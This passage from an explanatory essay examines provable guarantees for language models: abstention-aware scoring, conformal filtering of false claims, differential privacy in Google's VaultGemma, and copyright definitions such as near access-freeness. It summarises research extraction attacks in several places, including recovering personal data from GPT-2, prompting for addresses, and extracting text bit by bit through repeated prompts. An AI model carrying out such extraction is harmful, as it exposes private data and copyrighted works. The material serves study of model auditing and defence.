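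The firm has also partly done what Kalai and colleagues wanted by counting abstention in its main ranking. A breakdown by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka shows that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and declines the rest. A wrong guess carries half the weight of a right one, but the firm averages it over half as many questions, so it would lower the index as much as a right guess would raise it. One more guess would therefore raise the model's expected index only if the model were more than 50% confident.

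### Deleting doubtful claims

A scoring rule gives a model a reason to be careful but doesn't guarantee anything about its answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do offer a guarantee, and their method works with any language model because it changes only the finished answer. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to decide how cautious to be. For a 90% guarantee with 99 checked examples, it works as follows:

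1. The language model answers 99 questions, and a second program splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The program gives every claim a confidence score. One good way is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of those answers support the claim.
3. People check every claim. For each answer, they record the score of the highest-scoring false claim, because the filter would have to delete everything up to that score to remove all the falsehoods.
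4. The developer sorts the 99 recorded scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
5. For each new answer, the program deletes all claims that score at or below the cutoff and joins the rest into a new text.

Suppose an answer has four claims, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the third is false. The recorded score is 0.6. A filter that deletes every claim scoring 0.6 or lower removes the false claim, but also the true one that scored 0.3.

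Setting the cutoff at the 90th smallest of the 99 scores gives a 90% chance that the next filtered answer contains no false claims, provided the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, although nobody knows which it is. When all 100 scores are sorted, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cutoff, so the filter deletes every false claim. In general, the developer uses the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of examples and *α* is the acceptable error rate.

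The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the filter would then have to delete far more true claims to meet it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4. They used 50 questions from each of three sets and checked the claims themselves, with the help of Google, because they had found many errors in earlier checks by paid workers. The table shows how often an answer was entirely correct, and roughly what the filter removed:

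| | Before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Questions that people had typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

These are large improvements, and most filtered biographies remained informative despite losing some detail. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three terms and got one of them wrong. The filter removed the wrong step and the false total, which left the user with a correct partial solution and one term to work out.

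But the filter removes the most claims where the model is least reliable, and it can delete all of them. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that look up documents in several stages before they answer, and finds that a stricter target can still lead to fewer claims or an empty reply. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), which combines scores from several models, therefore aims to keep more claims as well as meet the guarantee.

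### Averages, judges and misleading truths

The 90% success rate is an average over questions like those in the checked set. If 80% of the questions are easy and the filter succeeds on 98% of them, it can fail on 42% of the hard ones and still meet the target. Someone who asks only about obscure people would then see the filter fail much more often than the guarantee suggests.

Most of the later work tries to fix this. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that the standard method missed its target within some categories, and that adjusting the cutoff to each question brought results closer to the target while keeping the overall guarantee. However, *Conditional Factuality Controlled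 LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee exactly 90% for every question from a finite number of examples unless it makes strong assumptions. The developer therefore has to choose which groups to protect, much as Amsterdam had to choose which groups of applicants to compare.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of checked examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their questions in half, set the cutoff on one half and tested it on the other, the share of correct answers matched the target on average but typically varied by about nine percentage points, partly because each half had only 25 answers. With 99 examples, the true success rate for a given cutoff would typically be within about three points of 90%. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the guarantee no longer applies,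 just as reweighting past cases in Amsterdam did not keep error rates equal for later applicants.

More fundamentally, the method relies on a judge of truth. The judge can be an expert, a paid worker or another program, and the guarantee is only that this judge would find nothing false. Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), for example, used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano both to split the answers into claims and to label them true or false. If 5% of the answers that such a judge approves contain a falsehood it missed, a 90% guarantee could mean that only 85.5% of answers are free of error. The judge's mistakes don't show up in the results when the same judge also does the final test.

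Even with a perfect judge, a text made up entirely of true claims can mislead. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4's answer listed four people called John Estes, among them a blues musician and an American football player, and included a request for more information about which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the musician. Every claim in it is true, but a user who wanted the football player would not know it was about the wrong man. The filter deletes claims because they are uncertain, regardless of how much they matter. A medical answer could keep the true claim that a drug relieves pain, omit the true warning not to take it with alcohol, and still count as fully correct.

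## Private data: a language model trained with differential privacy

A true statement can also do harm, as when a chatbot gives a stranger somebody's home address. Language models memorise some passages of their training data and can reproduce them word for word, and a few of those passages contain personal details. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, then the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy, which puts a proven limit on any one record's influence on the model. The guarantee applies to individual stretches of text about 750 words long rather than to people or their secrets, and VaultGemma stores much less knowledge than other models of its size.

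### What the definition promises

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) describes an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2. In another attack, on models trained on hospital notes, more than 4% of generated sentences containing a patient's name also gave one of that patient's real conditions. Such attacks keep improving, so a developer can't prove a model is safe by reporting that today's attacks failed.

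Differential privacy limits what training can do, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The definition compares two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. Training involves chance, so each set could lead to many different models. Let *A* be the training procedure and *S* any set of possible models, such as all the models that would give out Maria's phone number. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every *S*,

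P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*.

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any outcome. The largest possible factor is eᵋ, which is 1 when *ε* is 0. VaultGemma's *ε* is at most 2, so its factor is at most e², or about 7.4. Suppose 1 training run in a million would produce a model that gives out Maria's number even without her record. With her record, at most about 7.4 runs in a million would do so, plus *δ* (delta), a small amount by which the probability can exceed the limit set by the factor. VaultGemma's *δ* is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion.

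Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show what this means for someone trying to get a secret out of a model. If an attacker could guess the secret with probability *κ* without the record, the record can raise the chance of success to at most

*δ* + e^*ε* × *κ*.

For a random nine-digit number, *κ* is one in a billion, so the attacker's chance stays below 8 in a billion. The protection is much weaker for secrets that are easy to guess. Suppose the secret is whether Maria has a certain disease, and the attacker starts with a 50% chance of being right. The definition also limits how far a probability can fall, so the chance of a wrong guess can drop from 50% to no less than about 7%. In the worst case, the attacker is right about 93% of the time. Real leaks are usually much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

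The starting chance *κ* depends on everything else the attacker knows, including the rest of the training data. If Maria's number also appears in another record, it is no longer hard to guess, and the limit on her own record does little to protect it.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with an algorithm called DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, describe it as ordinary training with two additions, clipping and noise:

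1. The algorithm draws a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it calculates a gradient, the list of changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
3. If a gradient is longer than a limit *C*, the algorithm shrinks it to length *C*. With a limit of 1, for instance, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise to the total for each parameter, and changes the model accordingly. The noise has a standard deviation of *σ* × *C*, where developers choose the noise multiplier *σ*.

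Clipping matters most for unusual text. A phone number is hard for the model to predict, so it can produce a large gradient, and without clipping the model would memorize the number. The noise then hides the remaining influence. Random batches also help, because an attacker can't know which updates a given example affected.

VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 examples on average, and its noise multiplier was 0.614, so a single example could shift the total by at most 1.6 standard deviations of the noise in any direction. If 10,000 examples all shifted it by the maximum in the same direction, it would move by about 16,000 standard deviations. The model can therefore learn grammar, which appears in nearly every example, without learning a phone number that appears in only one.

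The noise affects every parameter, so its overall size grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This helps explain the main practical finding of *VaultGemma*, Google's blog post about the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). With a given amount of computing, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than developers would normally use.

### A private model and its test scores

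VaultGemma has one billion parameters. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's training data was the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Google had used for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own chips and published the model for anyone to download.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. The preparation software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Google chose this length partly to free up computing for larger batches. What counts as one private record therefore depends on how Google prepared its data, and has no particular connection to what anyone would want to keep private.

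The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All figures are percentages, and the chance column shows roughly what guessing would score:

| Test | Chance | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
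| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma answered 72% fewer trivia questions correctly than Gemma 3 1B, by far the largest relative loss. This fits how the algorithm works, because trivia depends on specific facts that may appear in only a few sequences. Some of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3 being a newer generation with a different training recipe. Google estimates that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

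To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as an approximate match if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. VaultGemma reproduced none of the sampled text, exactly or approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text.

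If a test finds no cases in a million random samples, the true rate is very probably below 3 in a million. But the training data contain nearly 13 billion sequences, so a rate of 3 in a million would still mean about 38,000 cases. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary text, whereas an attacker would concentrate on the text the model is most likely to have memorised.

### Seven copies of the same document

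Sinha and McKenna explain that, under this guarantee, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". The model can generally provide facts that occur in many sequences. They add that protecting all of a person's data together would be better wherever a developer can tell whose data are whose. Developers usually can't tell this for text from the web.

Google gave more weight to its better sources by sampling their documents more than once, usually fewer than three times but sometimes up to seven. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

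The definition still says something about copies, through a result called group privacy. Suppose that a document containing a secret appears seven times. Removing one copy changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e². Removing the next changes it by at most e² again, and after seven steps the limit is

e² × e² × e² × e² × e² × e² × e² = e¹⁴ ≈ 1,200,000.

In general, *k* copies turn *ε* into *k* × *ε*, so seven copies raise VaultGemma's *ε* from 2 to 14. The allowance *δ* also grows, to about 2 in 100,000. If an attacker could otherwise guess a secret with a chance of one in a billion, the limit on that chance is 8 in a billion with one copy and about 1 in 800 with seven. With two copies, the chance could rise by a factor of 55. The guarantee gives no useful limit for a text that thousands of websites have reposted.

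These are limits on what could happen, not predictions. Che and colleagues prove that multiplying *ε* by the number of copies overstates even the worst case. With *ε* at 2 and *δ* at 0, adding one copy of a passage can raise any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the model completes the passage correctly, by at most 0.76 on average. For seven copies, multiplying *ε* gives a limit of 0.999998, and the exact limit is 0.9994. The correction makes almost no practical difference here, because under either limit a model could go from almost never completing the passage to almost always completing it.

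### An audit of repeated text

In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on repeated text. They started from 15,000 passages in the Pile, a public collection of text that researchers use for training. Each passage of 100 tokens appeared there at least five times, and its first half had only one continuation anywhere in the collection. The researchers also excluded passages with simple repetitions, which a model could complete without having memorised them. They gave each model the first 50 tokens and counted how often it produced the other 50:

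| Model | Exact, one attempt | At most 10% different, one attempt | Exact, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% fewer passages word for word than Gemma 2 2B. Private training may not account for the whole difference, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large and larger models generally memorise more. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. Neither comparison model is a version of VaultGemma trained without differential privacy.

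Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, so the researchers couldn't confirm that it includes these passages. But in one example, the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters that programmers use to identify a file, and correctly produced the second half. That half has about 10²⁴ possible values, too many to guess by chance, so at least some of the test text must have been in the training data, though the number of copies is unknown.

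The result is consistent with both the theorem and Google's test. Even five copies of a text raise the theorem's limit from a factor of 7.4 to about 22,000, and popular text may have many more. Google's test drew random samples, most of which probably occur only once. But "no detectable memorization" doesn't mean that VaultGemma can't reproduce its training text.

Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 short prompts asking for the phone number, email or postal address of someone with a common first name. Two replies contained details that the researchers could match to real people, including the name and employer of a council worker in London. They caution that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation. A model that has learned how an organisation forms its email addresses could produce a real one by combining that pattern with a common name.

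*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a later audit in which researchers varied repetition by planting 1, 10 or 50 copies of each artificial secret in the data for a further round of training. They trained VaultGemma and three ordinary models in three ways: without protection, with clipping alone, and with both clipping and noise. This design separates the effects of clipping and noise.

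### Rare facts and false statements

An algorithm that can't learn a phone number from one document can't learn a historical date that way either, because it can't distinguish private facts from public ones. A private model could omit the facts it hasn't learned, but language models tend to fill such gaps with falsehoods, partly because some facts appear rarely in training.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this with GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters. GPT-J's original training data end in 2020. The researchers fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all on pages created after 2020. They then gave the model the titles and had it write the articles.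 Another language model split each text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The scores are the average percentage of claims that the article supported:

| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Private, *ε* = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Private, *ε* = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Not private | 37.7 | 56.1 |

On the AI articles, the score fell from 37.7 without privacy to 31.6 with *ε* at 8. The model had scored 32.9 before training on any of these articles, so the fall mostly reflects a failure to learn new facts. In a separate test on older articles, private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what the model already knew. The privacy guarantee was also weak by VaultGemma's standards, because an *ε* of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000.

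The automated checker agreed only weakly to moderately with people about whether a source supported a claim, so the researchers also asked graduate students in computer science to judge 30 pairs of articles for the model with *ε* at 16. Among the better articles, the average rating for truth fell from 0.51 to 0.43 and the rating for support in the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32, in line with the declines found by the automated checker.

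VaultGemma itself showed larger gaps, scoring 43.2 on the AI articles, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4 for Gemma 2 2B. On the science articles it scored 39.5, about the same as GPT-2's 39.1, although OpenAI finished GPT-2 before any of those articles existed and Google's training data probably included them.

The researchers suspect that noise makes the model spread its probability over more possible next words, and that many of the extra words lead to false statements. In a toy model of invented people, foods and places, adding more noise steadily raised the share of false combinations.

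They also measured how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it, by training GPT-2 on the capitals of imaginary countries for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With *ε* at 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. With *ε* at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total. This shows that differential privacy can stop a model from learning a fact altogether, not just slow it down. But the experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds can't apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned some trivia with *ε* at 2 from an enormous data set.

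Better engineering can narrow the gap, but there is a limit to how little noise the algorithm can use. Ertan and van Dijk studied a single pass through the data with *M* updates. They proved that the noise multiplier must be at least

1/√(2 ln *M*),

or else an attacker who sees every update can tell fairly reliably whether a given record was in the data. For 100,000 updates, the minimum is 0.21. With less noise than that, the best attacker could get both error rates down to 27% or lower, whereas guessing gives 50%. More updates hardly help, since going from a thousand to a million lowers the minimum only from 0.27 to 0.19. In their experiments, even this much noise made models substantially less accurate.

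VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 is well above the minimum, though its training amounted to about four passes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Its users also see only the finished model, not the 100,000 updates. Ertan and van Dijk therefore attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker in the standard definition rather than to the algorithm. A definition with a more realistic attacker might allow less noise, but someone would have to defend its assumption about what attackers can see.

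### Records and secrets

Three years before VaultGemma, Brown and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They argued that privacy depends on who tells what to whom, and that no way of dividing text into records can capture this. They drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether information is private depends on the setting in which people share it. For example, a doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

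In the main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Even if a developer protects everything Alice wrote, which is stronger than protecting single sequences, Bob's message to Charlie still contains her secret. His question to Alice about who will have the children also reveals it, even though it never mentions a divorce. Sometimes the person whose information is exposed has written nothing. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, for example, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange her insurance.

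Repeating a secret doesn't make it less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, for over a year before they published anything. If each had mentioned the investigation in one protected record, an *ε* of 2 for a single record would have become more than 600 for the group, a guarantee too weak to rule anything out. Yet a model that revealed the journalists' sources would have done far more damage than one that revealed one person's shopping list.

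Training can also violate privacy without any leak. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline, shared conversation data with a company to help improve customer service software. Someone who wrote to a counsellor during a breakdown could reasonably object to that use even if no model ever repeated their words. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about a record, but it doesn't address whether the developer should have had the record.

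A defender of the method can reply that no other way of training on such text puts any bound on the leak. Software that removes personal details from training data can find a phone number written in digits but may miss one spelled out in words, and nobody can say how much it misses. Removing duplicate documents reduces memorisation without eliminating it. Filters on a chatbot's output hide memorised text but leave it in the model. Brown and colleagues concede that training a model with differential privacy is better than training the same model without it, that its guarantees are provable where most alternatives rely on rules of thumb, and that the true leak is often smaller than the proved bound.

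The reply is correct about leaks from single records, which may be the main concern for a search history or a private diary. But it doesn't support the wider claim that a differentially private model preserves people's privacy. Brown and colleagues would prefer to train models only on text that its authors meant for the general public. That would also address the cases of Alice's divorce and the helpline, but someone would have to identify such text among trillions of words, and a public web page may contain details that somebody posted to harass another person.

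*Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) proposes a modified definition of differential privacy that protects only sensitive details and the surrounding words that could reveal them. This could preserve more accuracy, because harmless text needs no noise. But a person or program then has to recognise what is sensitive, a judgment the original definition avoids by treating every record alike.

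### Private fine-tuning

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest language model pretrained with differential privacy as of December 2026. Google's *vaultgemma 1b* page described it as the largest only "at the time of release", but *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, from November 2026, still uses it as its privately pretrained model. VaultGemma is tiny by current standards and has not had the further training that would turn it into a chatbot.

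Much of the practical interest is now in fine-tuning, where a company adapts an existing model to its own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented at a conference in June, describes Google's software for fine-tuning with differential privacy, which is meant to protect a company's data from extraction. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same approach to a model that suggests code as programmers type.

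The definition fits this work better than it fits training on web data. A hospital knows which notes belong to which patient, so it can treat each patient's whole file as one record, and few files will contain another patient's secrets. The guarantee then covers something close to what the patient cares about. It doesn't cover the model the hospital started from, which its developer almost certainly trained without differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning doesn't erase anything such a model has already memorised, and that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

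## Copyright: proofs that a model does not copy

Much of the text that language models memorise is public but belongs to someone, such as a novelist or a songwriter. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a mathematical limit on how far a model may copy such work, and a way to build models that stay within it. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can stay within the limit and still give its user a protected work word for word. Cohen's replacement for the limit prevents this, but it needs a kind of dataset that nobody could assemble for a large language model. Courts in London and Munich have reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model is itself a copy.

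### Distance from a model trained without the work

To prove copying in an American court, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who write the same poem independently have not copied each other. Vyas and colleagues turn this into a comparison between models, which they call near access-freeness. For each protected work *C* in the training data, they imagine a "safe" model trained without *C*. The real model *p* is near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every possible output *y* and every work *C*,

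log₂[*p*(*y* | *x*)/safe_*C*(*y* | *x*)] ≤ *k*.

The limit *k* is a number of bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. The real model can therefore be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe one to produce any given output. Adding up all the outputs that are substantially similar to *C* gives

P(real model copies *C*) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model copies *C*).

Suppose a model trained without a certain sonnet would write something substantially similar to it once in a trillion attempts. If *k* is 10, the factor is 1,024, so the real model would do so at most about once in a billion attempts. If *k* is 40, the factor is about a trillion, so the limit on the probability reaches 100% and rules nothing out.

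The safe model's chance of producing the sonnet also depends on the prompt. If a user pastes it in and asks for it back, both models will repeat it, and the real model still meets the definition. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody would blame a word processor for the same thing.

The definition resembles differential privacy but restricts only the model's output. A model could store its entire training set and still meet the definition, as long as it didn't reproduce the protected parts.

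### Combining two half-trained models

A developer can't train a separate safe model for every work on the internet. Vyas and colleagues get by with two:

1. The developer splits the training data in half, so that each protected work is in only one half.
2. The developer trains a model on each half. For any work, at least one of the two models is then safe.
3. For each possible output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It then scales these up so that they add to 100%.

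In their example, each half-model has memorised one work and produces it half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In this example, combining two models that each copy half the time produces a model that never copies. The combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and divides it by *Z*, the sum of these smaller values. No output becomes more than 1/*Z* times as likely as it was under either half-model, so the combined model is near access-free with *k* = log₂(1/*Z*). In the example, *Z* is ½, so *k* is one bit.

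Real models have far too many possible outputs for such a table. A more practical version trains a third model on all the data and discards any output that this model is more than 2ᵏ times as likely to produce as at least one of the half-models. The researchers tested it on an image generator trained on 50,000 tiny pictures plus many copies of two others. Without protection, the generator clearly reproduced both. With *k* at 500, the filter discarded 3.5% of the output, and none of 2,000 pictures that passed was a copy.

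The researchers estimate that a safe model would produce any particular picture, exact to the pixel, with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so exact copies would remain practically impossible even if that probability rose by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. But copyright also covers pictures that are merely similar, and the safe model's probability of producing one of those is unknown. Unless it is below about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the theorem gives no guarantee against them, so the experiment supports the filter better than it supports the proof.

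For small language models, *k* averaged 0.23 bits per token, while the text had about 3.2 bits of unpredictability per token. Over 100 tokens, the bound would let a model be up to about 7 million times as likely as a safe model to write a given passage, but the safe model's chance of writing it would be around 2⁻³²⁰. This calculation assumes every token is average, which the researchers admit is not strictly true. Two half-models probably disagree most about a passage that only one of them has memorised, so *k* is likely to be largest for the passages that most need protection.

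Repetition is also a problem, because if a work appears in *m* records, the developer may need to split the training data into *m* + 1 parts to be sure that one of them lacks it. A song whose lyrics are on 1,000 websites could require 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data.

### How a model can comply and still copy

Cohen builds the first counterexample from an observation by the computer scientist Thomas Steinke. It exploits the fact that the two-model method lets *k* vary from prompt to prompt:

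1. A developer adds a lookup table to an ordinary model. The table lists every work in the training data under a description of its ideas.
2. The developer splits the data as before, and Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* ends up in the first half.
3. A user asks for advice in rhyme about making one's way through life. Model 1 finds the matching entry and outputs the book with a probability of 100%. Model 2 has no such entry, so it writes as an ordinary model would. It gives every possible text some tiny probability, and this book might get 10⁻³⁰⁰.
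4. The smaller of the two values is 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the book and zero for everything else. Scaling up turns 10⁻³⁰⁰ into 100%.

The user asked only for the book's ideas, which copyright does not protect, yet the combined model outputs the whole book every time. It still satisfies the definition for this prompt, with *k* at about 997 bits, a limit too loose to rule anything out.

Requiring one small *k* for all prompts does not prevent copying, because the limit applies to each prompt separately. Cohen's second counterexample uses a safe model that answers every prompt with 0 or 1, with equal probability. When *k* is 1, the real model may make either answer up to twice as likely, so it can give one answer every time. It can therefore answer the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, "2" with the second, and so on. Extracting a novel of 500,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take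 four million prompts. A smaller *k* only slows this down. When *k* is 0.1, the model can give the correct bit about 53.6% of the time, and a user who repeats each prompt often enough can take the majority answer.

Satisfying a definition that permits these models can't prove that a model doesn't copy. Nobody is likely to build either one, though, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may offer useful protection in many natural settings.

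Cohen also discusses some experimental evidence of weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. Given a picture's original caption, the generator copied the picture in 0.40% of single attempts. An attacker who tried repeatedly and kept the closest result succeeded 13.64% of the time. With prompts designed for the attack, these rates were 8.52% and 77.36%. The protection they tested kept a fixed share of the outputs, whereas the original filter applies a fixed *k*, so Cohen treats the results as strong but not conclusive evidence.

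### Blameless users in a clean room

Cohen's own definition covers everything a person does with a model, including asking many questions, drawing on outside knowledge and editing the result. No model can stop someone from deliberately copying a book, since they can type it out themselves, so the definition protects only "blameless" users. It identifies these users using an idea from engineering.

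A company that wants to make a product compatible with a rival's may set up a clean room, where engineers work from a description of what the rival's product does, without access to the product itself. Any resemblance in what they build is then the result of independent work, provided they weren't already familiar with the original.

Cohen imagines the same user, with the same knowledge and habits, working with a model whose developer had removed a protected work and everything derived from it from the training data. The user is *β*-blameless if, whichever work the developer removes, the chance of producing something substantially similar to it is at most *β*. The same limit applies to protected works that were never in the data. A training method gives clean-room protection if every *β*-blameless user has at most a small chance *κ* of copying any protected work with the real model.

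Suppose Alice is writing a children's book and owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham*. If she is careful, she would be very unlikely to copy it in the clean room, so the definition protects her. Someone who pastes the text into the prompt would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition doesn't protect them. The person who asked for rhyming advice is blameless, because the lookup table would have no entry for Dr. Seuss's book if the book weren't in the data. The lookup model therefore fails Cohen's definition, as it should.

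Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could keep *β* between one in a million and one in a billion, but admits having no good argument for this beyond the conviction that people avoid copying every day.

### Why the dataset has to be golden

Researchers had long suspected that differential privacy would prevent copying. Cohen proves that it provides clean-room protection if the dataset is golden, meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any one protected work. The proof has three steps:

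1. In a golden dataset, removing a work and everything derived from it removes at most one record.
2. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record. The real chance of copying that work is therefore at most e^*ε* × *β* + *δ*.
3. Adding this up for all *N* protected works in the data, plus *β* for works outside it, gives the limit

*κ* = (e^*ε* × *N* + 1) × *β* + *N* × *δ*.

With *ε* at 5, *δ* at 0 and 200,000 protected works, *κ* is about 30 million times *β*. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a *β* of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A bestselling novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (The paper prints 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but its formula gives these smaller numbers.) The toast writer's *β* is just within the range that Cohen thinks people can achieve, but the novelist's is far outside it, and Cohen suggests that such a novelist could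 do without the model.

The sum in step 3 is pessimistic, since someone drawing a realistic bird runs no risk of copying the Cat in the Hat. But the theorem scales poorly with the number of protected works. With *ε* at 2, as for VaultGemma, and *β* at one in a billion, a billion protected works would give an upper limit of about 7.4 on the probability of copying, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

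If the dataset isn't golden, step 1 fails. A poem that appears in seven records gets the same weakened guarantee as a repeated passage in VaultGemma's training data. Deleting identical copies isn't enough, because a parody or a long quotation also includes part of the original. A golden dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies, because that painting is out of copyright. Licensing the adaptations doesn't solve the problem either, because a model could still learn to reproduce the original from them.

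Cohen thinks experts could assemble a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items at considerable expense, but calls one large enough for pretraining "hopeless". Fine-tuning an existing model is more realistic, but the clean room would then contain that model. If the model has memorised a novel, an innocent request might produce the novel even in the clean room. The user would then count as blameworthy under the definition and have no protection.

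### What courts count as a copy

Vyas and colleagues hoped that near access-freeness could help show that an output was close to one produced without access to the work. The legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that copyright law doesn't excuse copying on the grounds that a model without access to the work might have produced the same thing. Cohen agrees, since if an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the developer did have access to that work. A guarantee can still make such outputs rare.

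Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind are too strict, because they also restrict lawful uses of a work, and too lenient, because they fail when a work's wording appears in many other documents. Cohen replies that a condition meant only to be sufficient may be too strict but must not be too lenient. The golden dataset is meant to prevent that leniency.

American law permits some copying without permission as fair use. The definitions do not account for fair use, which makes them cautious about outputs, since a lawful parody could count as a copy. But neither definition settles whether a developer may train on a work, a central issue in many lawsuits. In October 2026, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and two other companies asked an American court to dismiss claims over about 104,000 car photographs. They argued, among other things, that the training was fair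 use, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

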